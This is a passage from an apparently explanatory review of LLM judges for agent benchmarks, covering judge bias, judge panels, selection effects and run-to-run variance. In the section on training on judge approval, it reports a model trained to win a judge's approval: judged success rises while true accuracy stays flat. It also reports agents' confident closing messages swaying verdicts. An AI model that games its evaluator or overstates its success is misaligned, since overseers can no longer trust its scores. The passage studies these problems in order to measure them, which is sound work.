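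The same problem arises outside coding. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (Y = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (Y = 0.38). Separate error rates for each model avoided the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

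Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's Youden index for every model they compare, and the difference between the indices. A large difference is a warning, but a comparison can still be wrong when the difference is small. In mathematics, the difference for Mistral Large was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were nearly equal in accuracy, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

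### Testing a sample of both versions

When tests or expert reviews are too expensive to run on everything, a developer can audit a sample. In a paired audit, the developer picks tasks at random, obtains the true result for both versions on each, and averages the differences. The judge can still help, because its verdicts on all the tasks are cheap:

estimate = D + λ(G_all − G_audit)

D is the average true difference on the audited tasks. G_all and G_audit are the average judged differences on all the tasks and on the audited ones, and λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge favours the new version more strongly on the audited tasks than on the full set, the second term corrects for this. Since the audited tasks are a random sample, G_all and G_audit are equal on average, so a bias in the judge cancels whatever its cause. The method is PPI++, a form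 of prediction-powered inference.

Li simulated audits of 80 of the SWE-bench tasks. The 95% interval for the difference averaged 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 points with it, which is about 5% narrower. Giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) widened the interval to 19.8 points.

The judge adds so little because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same issues. Only the issues where their results differ show which version is better, and the judges were not good at identifying them. The judge can reduce the number of tasks that need a true result by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judged and true differences across tasks. The median correlation was 0.21, which limits the reduction to about 4.5%.

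Audits also need many tasks. If two versions of an agent get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five points, a developer would need true results on about 778 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap on future tasks. A judge with a correlation of 0.46, typical of Li's web-agent data, would reduce this to 613. Both numbers exceed the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, before allowing for variation between runs, so improvements this small are hard to establish on the benchmark by any method.

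### The agent's message and the judge's strictness

The judges of web and desktop agents relied heavily on the agent's own account. Li tested whether a coding agent's message can also persuade a judge to pass its patch, using patches from 21 agents on 100 issues. Each judge assessed every patch three times, in random order: once without a message, once with the agent's final message, and once with a message that the same agent had written about another issue.

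The message made no detectable difference to the share of failed patches accepted, which changed by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The upper ends of the 95% intervals were between 1.0 and 3.5 points, which rules out a large average effect. The message from another issue had no detectable effect either.

This seems to contradict Advani's finding that a confident closing message changed about a quarter of verdicts on customer-service runs, but the two experiments differed. Advani replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success, while Li added whatever the agent had originally written. The coding judges also saw the complete patch, so they had less need to rely on the agent's account. Neither result shows how reading the agent's full reasoning would affect a coding judge's verdict.

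Judges can also be too strict. Li had four judges assess old τ-bench conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o acted as customer-service agents. In the online shop tasks, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. One of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, instead rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

The cause was at least partly the policy's rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking this rule does not affect the reference score. Claude broke it an average of 7.4 times per successful shop conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. Across the shop and airline tasks, Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's (about 68%). It cited the rule in 32% of the Claude rejections and none of the GPT-4o rejections. Most rejections had other stated reasons, which Li did not analyse in the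 same detail.

Whether Sol was wrong depends on what "success" means. Li's prompt told the judges to require compliance with the policy, and Sol applied that standard more literally than the others did. If the developer cares only about the database, Sol measured the wrong thing. *GAUGE* (2026) found another gap between approval and results. Customer satisfaction was unrelated to task success, so a judge that agrees with human ratings can still rank agents wrongly.

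### Picking the answer that the judge prefers

The judges did not influence the patches Li's agents wrote. A judged score can rise much further when the judge also chooses which answer to submit. Chenyu Zhou measured this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using judges that see the problem and a proposed answer but no correct solution.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The same model then judged the programs, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47%, while 27% passed the tests. When the judge could choose among all 16, its pass rate rose to about 88%, but only 29% of the chosen programs passed the tests, so the gap between judged and tested success grew from 20 points to 59.

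Simple probability explains the growth. If a model cannot solve a problem, all 16 of its programs are wrong. If the judge accepts each wrong program 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Real programs for the same problem resemble each other, so the chance still rises with each attempt, but more slowly.

Zhou had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, and ran some of these models with both a strict and a more lenient instruction. The table gives judged success minus tested success, in points, when each judge chose among 16 programs. A negative number means the judge passed fewer programs than passed the tests.

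| Judge | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +58.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | +37.8 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | +52.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10.6 | +72.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −9.4 | +15.5 |

The programs and their test results were identical in both columns, so the wording alone moved Llama's gap by 83 points, without making Llama a better judge. In a related test on single programs, Llama accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones under the strict wording, compared with 97% and 92% under the lenient wording. A judged score is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark publishes the judge's exact prompt.

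Selection by a judge can also bring real gains. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, each from a different model. The chosen patches passed the tests on 78.2% of tasks, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 76.8% for the best of them. Choosing a passing patch whenever there was one would have reached 84.4%. The judge captured about a quarter of the possible gain over the average and beat the best model by seven tasks out of 500. Because the tests produced the final score, the judge's mistakes could not inflate it. Selection inflates scores when the benchmark's own judge shares the preferences of the judge that made the selection.

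### Solving the problem first

A judge could avoid being misled by a plausible answer if it worked out its own answer first. Suppose it does so without any influence from the proposed answer and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake itself. Its false-pass rate therefore has an upper limit:

f ≤ 1 − r

where r is the share of those problems that the judge solves correctly.

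Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as the judge. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A judge that solved 93% of the problems independently could not have accepted more than 7%, so the proposed answer must have influenced its calculation. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the proposed answer was still visible.

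The method worked less well for code. When the judge had 16 programs to choose from, writing its own solution first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7. Qwen3-14B did no better than the 8B model, with a gap of 22.5. One difficulty is that two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge cannot simply check for an exact match, and the limit on f no longer strictly applies.

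The judge's ability is the larger obstacle. A model that cannot solve a problem may compare the agent's work with its own wrong answer, and can then reject good work and accept errors like the ones it made. The method is therefore least useful on the hardest benchmarks, where even the best available judge fails many of the tasks.

### Training on the judge's approval

Developers can also train a model to produce answers that a judge accepts. Zhou did this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself, and training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on new questions rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

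In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the known solution and kept everything else the same. The gap between judged and true success did not grow, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. Zhou also tried rewarding answers that matched a solution the judge had worked out without seeing the agent's answers. This prevented the inflation too, but accuracy did not improve.

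The wrong answers that training produced also misled judges not used in training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the model's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, while Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% before and 92% afterwards. Checking a judge's choices with another LLM is therefore weaker evidence than running tests. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that letting a judge choose among 40 answers to open-ended questions raised scores by 17.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for a choice among four, but a separate LLM awarded those scores. Some of the gain may be real, but a bias shared by the two models towards the same kind of answer would produce a similar result.

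Zhou's largest gaps between judged and true success come from unusual conditions. The models were small, and the one in training had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Judged success can exceed true success by at most the share of wrong answers, so the score of a model with 20% accuracy can be overstated by up to 80 points. When Zhou let the models reason normally, their accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

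Low accuracy did not always lead to inflation. When Gemma 3 12B was both the trained model and the judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five training runs and did not rise in the other two.

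## Panels of judges and what their average conceals

An obvious remedy for an unreliable LLM judge is to use several. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses three. The agent plays a lawyer, and a simulated client describes a real court case from one side. After up to ten exchanges with the client, the agent must submit a memo on the case. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compare the conversation and the memo with the court's findings and with a list of points from legal experts, such as a question the lawyer should have asked. For each point, a judge gives 1 if the lawyer covered it and 0 otherwise.

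When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the mean is 0.67, a mark that no judge gave. This is an example of mean anchoring. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median, or middle mark, which here is 1. On yes-or-no marks the median works like a majority vote, so one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot change the result.

*FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well language models understand industrial robots, also takes the median of three judges when it scores troubleshooting advice. It scores its other questions by rule. The model that led on the rule-scored questions came fourth of six on the judged ones. The judged questions test a different skill, so the ranking may have changed because of the questions, the scoring or both.

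### Where the choice between mean and median matters

Zhang and colleagues recalculated 168,383 three-judge scores with the mean to see what difference the choice of rule makes. Each score is the share of points or facts that passed in one consultation. The counts they give for the separate measures do not add up to this total.

| Measure | Average change | Scores that change by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
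| Legal issues addressed in the memo | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Questions the lawyer should have asked | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Memo claims supported by the consultation | 0.037 | 28.7% |
| Facts mentioned in the memo | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Facts treated correctly in the memo | 0.035 | 25.9% |

The rule matters most on the first two measures, which call for the most professional judgement. But the table does not measure how much the judges disagreed. For three marks a ≤ b ≤ c,

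mean − median = [(c − b) − (b − a)] / 3

which is zero whenever the middle mark lies halfway between the other two. Marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a mean and a median of 0.5, although two of the judges could not be further apart. The published changes are also absolute values, so they do not reveal whether the mean would raise or lower the scores.

The median also conceals dissent, since marks of 1, 1 and 0 have the same median as 1, 1 and 1. If the dissenting judge found a real fault, the answer still gets full marks under the median, whereas the mean takes off a third. Full marks are correct if the dissenter was mistaken, but neither rule takes into account which judge was right.

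Disagreement can also disappear before anyone combines the scores, if each judge reports only the share of points it accepted. Suppose an answer is graded on three points. The first judge accepts points 1 and 2, the second accepts 2 and 3, and the third accepts 1 and 3. Each judge reports two-thirds, so the mean and median are two-thirds and the spread is zero. Yet the judges disagreed about every point, and a majority vote on each point would have given the answer full marks.

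### Removing the contestant's own vendor

DLawBench takes the median of three judges' marks, but removes a judge when the agent comes from the same company. That leaves two marks, which have no majority, so Zhang and colleagues average them. The leaderboard therefore mixes two scoring rules. The top five models all come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and have a two-judge mean, while Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in sixth place has a three-judge median. On the main measure of legal reasoning, fifth place scores 0.440 and sixth 0.435. A difference that small could come from the scoring rule or from the absence of one judge. If Claude Opus 4.6 marks more strictly than the other two judges, for instance, Anthropic's models gain from its removal.

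It is unclear whether the problem is large enough to justify this. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer 420 questions and judge each other's answers and their own. Most models rated their own answers higher than the other models did, but several rated them about the same or lower.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing a vendor with a judge affected an agent's score in *AURA-Eval*, a benchmark of how agents handle risk. For four agents that shared a vendor with a judge, they replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rescored the outputs. The share of actions rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and every change was small enough to be due to chance. Replacing a judge keeps the panel at three, so the same scoring rule applies to every agent, though the judges differ.

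### A negative alpha and a doubtful defence

In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) prefers the mean of the judges' scores. Scylla is a framework for testing how prompts, tools and other additions affect a coding agent. In the trial run, Claude Code wrote a program that prints "Hello, World!" once in each of seven configurations. Three Anthropic models, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, marked each result between 0 and 1, and the final score was the mean of their marks.

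The judges hardly agreed. Villmow reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.117. This coefficient compares the disagreement between judges on the same run with the disagreement one would expect if someone had dealt out all the marks at random:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical marks, D_o is the average squared difference between two marks for the same run, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, about 0 when marks for the same run differ as much as marks for different runs, and negative when marks for the same run differ more.

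Alpha therefore depends on how much the runs differ as well as on the judges. In Scylla, nearly all the marks lay between 0.93 and 1.00, which makes D_e tiny. Suppose three judges give every one of seven runs 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. They never differ by more than 0.07, but alpha is −0.43. If one run is replaced with a failure that all three judges mark 0.10, alpha rises to 0.99, although the marks for the other six runs are unchanged. So even with a negative alpha, seven nearly identical programs cannot show whether Villmow's judges are good or bad. Villmow reasonably expects agreement to be higher on harder tasks.

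Villmow's defence of the mean is less convincing. Villmow argues that it gives stable scores despite the judges' disagreement, and that it captures the true quality by balancing Haiku's marks of 1.00 against Opus's 0.93. But each configuration ran only once, so there was no second score to check for stability. The averages range only from 0.943 to 0.983 because the judges' marks are themselves close together.

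Averaging balances out the judges' errors only if they err in opposite directions. Villmow also calls the perfect marks incorrect and attributes them to lenient judges. Opus regularly took off points for leftover cache files that Haiku overlooked. If Opus was right, a run with marks of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.93 deserved 0.93. The two inflated marks raise the mean to 0.977, and the median would be even further off, at 1.00.

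Disagreement between the judges hardly affected which runs passed in the trial, since every run scored far above the pass mark of 0.60. It matters more when comparing configurations, because the best and worst averages were 0.040 apart, while two judges typically differed by 0.033 to 0.045 on the same run. A judge that is equally lenient towards every configuration does not affect the comparison, but the judges' differences were not that regular, since the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.71 to −0.35. Villmow acknowledges that the trial is too small for serious conclusions about the configurations.

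### Agreement on systems and on single runs

Judges can rank the agents on a larger benchmark almost identically and still often disagree about individual results. Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVideoBench*, asked nine agents to make videos, such as a lesson or an animated chart with narration, entirely from code. The benchmark has 239 tasks, each with about 54 specific checks and five quality ratings.

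Three panels scored every video: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol for the pictures and a Qwen model for the sound.

| What the panels had to agree on | Agreement between two panels |
|---|---|
| Ranking of the nine agents | correlation 0.95–0.98 |
| Quality score of a single video | correlation 0.44–0.50 |
| Which of two videos for the same task is better | 66–70% |
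| Whether a video passes one check | 91–95% (κ = 0.42–0.54) |

The last row shows why raw agreement can mislead. The formula for Cohen's κ is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. The two Gemini panels agreed on 94.6% of checks with a κ of 0.54, which implies a P_e of about 88%. Most videos pass most checks, so two panels would usually agree even if neither had watched the video.

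The contrast between the first two rows is mostly a matter of averaging. Let r be the correlation between two panels on single videos, B the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents, and n the number of videos per agent. If the panels' disagreements have nothing to do with which agent made the video, their averages for each agent will correlate at

[B + (r − B)/n] / [B + (1 − B)/n]

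With r = 0.47, n = 239 and B of only 0.1, this is 0.98. Panels that often disagree about individual videos can therefore produce nearly identical rankings.

The rankings also closely matched people's preferences. Human annotators compared pairs of videos without knowing which agents had made them, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the three-panel mean. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit and colleagues found similar evidence on two sets of questions with known answers, where the marks models received from other models had correlations of 0.90 and 0.87 with their true accuracy.

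A high rank correlation can still hide an error about a particular agent. In Diao and colleagues' results, the panels gave GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly equal mean scores, 3.736 and 3.735 out of 5. The human comparisons put GLM about 200 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to people preferring its video about 76% of the time. Nearly a quarter of Sol's playable videos had no audio track. Averaging over 239 tasks does not cancel an error tied to one agent, just as averaging did not cancel the coding judges' extra leniency towards stronger agents.

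Panels that agree on how agents rank can still give them very different scores. The benchmark's strictest measure counts a task as a success only if the video fails none of its essential checks. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 83.7%, 93.3% or 51.9% of tasks, depending on the panel. The published figure is the mean, 76.3%, which is more than seven points from the nearest panel's result. The median would have been 83.7%. Diao and colleagues conclude that only the three-panel mean is suitable for comparing agents. They may be right, but a reader can't tell from the mean whether Opus succeeds on half of the tasks or on nearly all of them.

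Averaging the three panels' scores brought a modest gain on single videos. With ties counted as half right, each panel alone chose the video that people preferred in 63% to 67% of pairs, and the mean of the three did so in 72%. The panels agreed with people 63% of the time when the two videos' mean scores differed by less than 0.2, and 86% of the time when the scores differed by at least 0.5.

A stable total can hide individual changes even when the total is a simple count. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint, describes an exercise in which scripted players attempt actions and a die roll decides whether they succeed. Either a fixed rulebook or a panel of AI judges set the number the roll had to reach. With the same rolls, using the median of four judges instead of the rulebook's number changed 40 of 378 outcomes. The number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went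 one way and 16 the other. The exercise has no correct answers, so these counts don't show whether the rulebook or the panel was better.

### Unanimous and split verdicts

*AURA-Eval* suggests that verdicts are most likely to be wrong when judges disagree, which would make disagreement useful information. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but the computer is running a monitor for intensive-care patients. Judges decide whether the agent noticed the risk, what kind of action it took and whether that action was safe.

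To check the five LLM judges, Shang and colleagues had three people independently label each of 243 outputs, deliberately including some on which the judges had split. The human reference label matched the judges' most common verdict in 76.5% of the cases that had one, and in 97.7% of the cases where all five agreed.

The published figures allow a closer estimate for safety, where the verdict is either safe or unsafe. The panel matched the human label on 66 of 84 outputs overall and on 97.4% of those where the judges were unanimous. The judges must therefore have been unanimous on 38 or 39 outputs and wrong on one of them. On the other 45 or 46, the majority was right about 62% or 63% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

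Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Two annotators gave the same safety label in 88.9% of cases, and probably disagreed most on the outputs that also divided the judges. They agreed only 63.8% of the time on whether the agent had noticed the risk (alpha = 0.512), so Shang and colleagues base their main claims on the other two questions.

They also exclude outputs without a majority verdict from their main results. With the three judges used for the final scoring, this affected 10 of the 243 test cases. Excluding them is more honest than inventing a middling mark, but these cases are probably harder than average, and the remaining scores may look more certain than they should.

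*DLawBench* compares its panel of judges with ten legal experts, who reviewed 422 points. The panel matched the experts' majority on 95.5% of them. That is a strong result, but Zhang and colleagues do not report separate figures for points on which the judges were unanimous and points on which they split. If the judges were unanimous on most points, the panel could do well overall and still be unreliable on the rest.

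### Mistakes that the judges share

The case for a panel rests on the hope that its members make different mistakes. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has the variance

(σ² / J) · [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

A mean of n fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

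n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent judges. Five are equivalent to about 1.5, and even an unlimited number to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The results of Shang and colleagues fit this pattern. Going from three judges to five raised agreement with the human labels only from 74.7% to 76.5%.

Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.609 over all 66 pairs of their 12 judges, with large differences between pairs. The video panels' correlations were somewhat lower, at 0.44 to 0.50. These are correlations between marks, while the formula requires correlations between errors, and marks also correlate because good answers deserve higher ones. Three judges would count as three independent ones if all the agreement in *Agents-as-Peers* came from real differences in quality, because their errors would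 then be uncorrelated, and as about 1.35 if none of it did. Finding the true number between these limits requires comparing several judges' marks with known correct ones and correlating the errors. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may agree because they share preferences, training data or systematic errors.

Judges can share part of their error. If judge j's error is b + e_j, where b is the shared part and e_j is the judge's own, then the mean error is b plus the mean of the e_j, and the median error is b plus their median. Taking the mean or median score reduces the individual part but leaves b unchanged. Similarly, if every judge passes the same failed run, it also passes under a majority vote or a unanimity requirement.

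The video benchmark provides an example of such an error. Annotators could label both videos in a pair as bad. Diao and colleagues found that the panels gave these videos an average score of 3.81 out of 5, the same average as the other videos. The panels could rank videos in roughly the right order, but their scores did not show when neither video in a pair was acceptable.

Choosing judges from different vendors, as DLawBench and *AURA-Eval* do, may reduce errors that come from similar training. But it does not fix faults in the material that all the judges receive, such as a record that omits the booking database or a rubric that, like ComtradeBench's, has no criterion for whether the data is real.

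### What each rule and remedy costs

Averaging also doesn't correct leniency. If three judges each accept 20% of failures and reject 10% of successes, the mean of their verdicts has the same error rates. The table applies these rates to an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time, assuming the judges err independently.

| Rule | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
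| Mean | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Majority (median) | 10.4% | 2.8% | 45% |
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 27.1% | 30% |

For the mean, the first two columns show the average share of credit wrongly given or withheld. If the judges always made the same mistakes, all three rules would produce 48%.

Requiring a unanimous pass nearly eliminates false passes when the judges' errors are independent, but each additional judge is another chance to reject good work. In the example, the score is 10 points too low as a result. Real judges' errors are somewhere between independent and identical, so the outcome is hard to predict.

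Im's customer-service results give an idea of the exchange. Consider GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as a panel, using their verdicts on complete transcripts without the policy document. They passed 10, 9 and 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, and they failed 1, 4 and 11 of the 55 fully correct episodes. These totals limit what a panel could have achieved, however the individual verdicts overlapped:

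| Rule | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8–11 | 0–5 |
| Unanimity | 3–6 | 11–16 |

Requiring all three judges to pass an episode would have caught several more forbidden writes, but it would also have failed between a fifth and almost a third of the correct episodes. At least three forbidden writes would still have passed because all three judges missed them. A majority vote would have caught hardly more of these errors than the weakest judge did.

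Publishing each judge's marks and their spread takes much less work, because the benchmark has already collected the marks. Readers learn far more from the separate results for Claude Opus 5.5 than from 76.3%. Leaderboards would have to show more than one number, though, and readers would have to decide how to interpret a wide range. The spread is also an imperfect warning, because a mistake that all the judges make doesn't show up in it. In the refereed exercise, Epstein recorded how far apart the four judges were on each ruling and found that this did not reveal which rulings were fragile.

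Judging also takes time and money. Each extra judge has to read every run, and in the Scylla trial the three judges took 77% to 86% of the total time. Villmow suggests calling Opus, the expensive judge, only when the two cheaper ones disagree, but the cheaper judges can agree on a mark that Opus would not give. Haiku gave a perfect mark to five of the trial's seven runs and Sonnet to four, so they must have agreed on a perfect mark at least twice. Opus never gave one, and it was the judge that noticed the leftover files, but under Villmow's rule it would not have been called on those runs.

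Having people review split verdicts puts their effort where the judges are least reliable. When three judges each answer yes or no, every split produces two disagreeing pairs, so the share of splits is half the sum of the three pairwise disagreement rates. For the checks in *VibeVideoBench*, those rates were 5.4%, 8.7% and 8.4%. If every verdict was pass or fail, the panels split on about 11% of checks, or about 11,700 checks across the 1,927 videos that all three judged. At one minute per check, a person would need about 195 hours to review them. Zhang and colleagues paid their legal experts the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour for validation, and at that rate the review would cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000.

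One reviewer may not be enough, since two of the legal experts agreed on only 89.4% of points. Using three reviewers would triple the bill. Reviewing only the split verdicts would also leave every unanimous mistake in place, including the forbidden writes that all three judges passed. To find those, the benchmark's developers would also have to send reviewers a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If 2.3% of them are wrong, as in *AURA-Eval*, a sample of 200 would contain between four and five mistakes on average, enough to show that the problem exists but too few to measure it precisely.

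## Repeated runs of one agent and the reporting of the best

Publishing the best of several runs overstates what an agent usually achieves, even when software tests do the scoring. The size of the overstatement depends on how much scores vary from run to run.

### Twelve configurations, ten runs each

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-Preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Mistral's Devstral 2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym.

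They also tried two temperatures for each model: 0 and the model's recommended setting, which was between 0.2 and 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it should always pick the most likely token, while higher settings give less likely tokens a chance.

That makes 12 configurations. Each was run ten times, with one attempt at every issue per run, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

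| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

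Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores repeatable. The standard deviation at that setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points across the six configurations. The paper's abstract puts it at more than 1.5 points, which is true of only three of them. The standard deviation was larger than at the recommended setting in four configurations and no smaller in the other two. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. DeepSWE also scored 11 to 15 points lower at temperature 0.

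If each issue i has its own success probability pᵢ and the outcomes are independent, the variance of a full run's score on N issues is

σ² = (1/N²) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If an agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each of the 500 issues, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs. DeepSWE averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, but its standard deviation was only 1.5 points, probably because it almost always solves some issues and almost never solves others, and neither kind adds much variation. By the same calculation, scores would vary more on benchmarks with fewer tasks.

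### How one word changes the outcome

Even at temperature 0, a model's output can vary between runs because its calculations are not exactly repeatable. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can change the rest of the output. Tools can add further variation, for instance through timing.

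Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token at which pairs of runs differed. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen, the medians were the 9th and the 32nd. Even at temperature 0, these median splits came within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one example, Qwen had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists that are split into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one planned to search for the relevant class, and the other planned to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

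Most early differences cannot matter this much. Devstral 2 in nano-agent succeeded on all five attempts for about 49% of the issues, although its runs also diverged early. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow on longer tasks, where differences have more room to build up, but they did not test this.

### What the best run adds

For normally distributed scores, publishing the best run raises the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations with three runs, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The table applies these multiples to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in the study.

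| Runs made | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| 10 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.8 |

The measured scores roughly match these predictions. Qwen's best run in R2E-Gym was 2.5 points above its average, against a predicted 2.2. DeepSWE's best run in nano-agent was only 1.0 point above its average, against a predicted 1.5. Those DeepSWE scores extended further below the average than above it, and they were the only set of the twelve to fail a test of normality. Ten scores are too few for such a test to detect moderate departures from normality, so the multiples are only a guide.

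A gain of 1.7 points is close to the improvements of 2 to 3 points often claimed for new models and methods. If two agents are equally good, but one developer publishes a single run and the other publishes the best of five, the second agent will appear 1.7 points better on average.

The comparison can be unfair even if both developers publish their best of five. With standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.8 points, the steadier agent gains 0.8 points and the more erratic one gains 2.1, an advantage of 1.3 points. Publishing the average of all five runs avoids this and requires no extra runs.

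### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each of two agents makes n full runs, and both have the standard deviation σ. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs

n ≥ 2 · [(1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ]² ≈ 16 · (σ / Δ)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the result is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

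| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per agent | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With one run per agent and a standard deviation of 1.5, only differences of about 6 points or more are reliably detectable. If one agent is truly 2 points better, the worse agent will still score higher in about 17% of single-run comparisons.

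The formula treats σ as known. A developer who estimates it from the same runs needs about one more run per agent. The result also applies only to the benchmark's own 500 issues. Jiapeng Li's much larger requirement of 778 tasks to detect a five-point difference was for future tasks, so it included luck in the choice of tasks, which repeated runs cannot remove.

The 80 full runs of Qwen and DeepSWE took about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 44 per run. Comparing two such agents with nine runs each would take nearly 800 GPU-hours. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a burden for universities, including their own.

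### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated runs also let researchers estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). When k is 1, both equal pass@1, the average success rate. Many papers report pass@1 from only one full run, and Bjarnason and colleagues complain that few give the number of runs.

If an agent has made m attempts at each of N tasks and succeeded cᵢ times on task i, the estimates are

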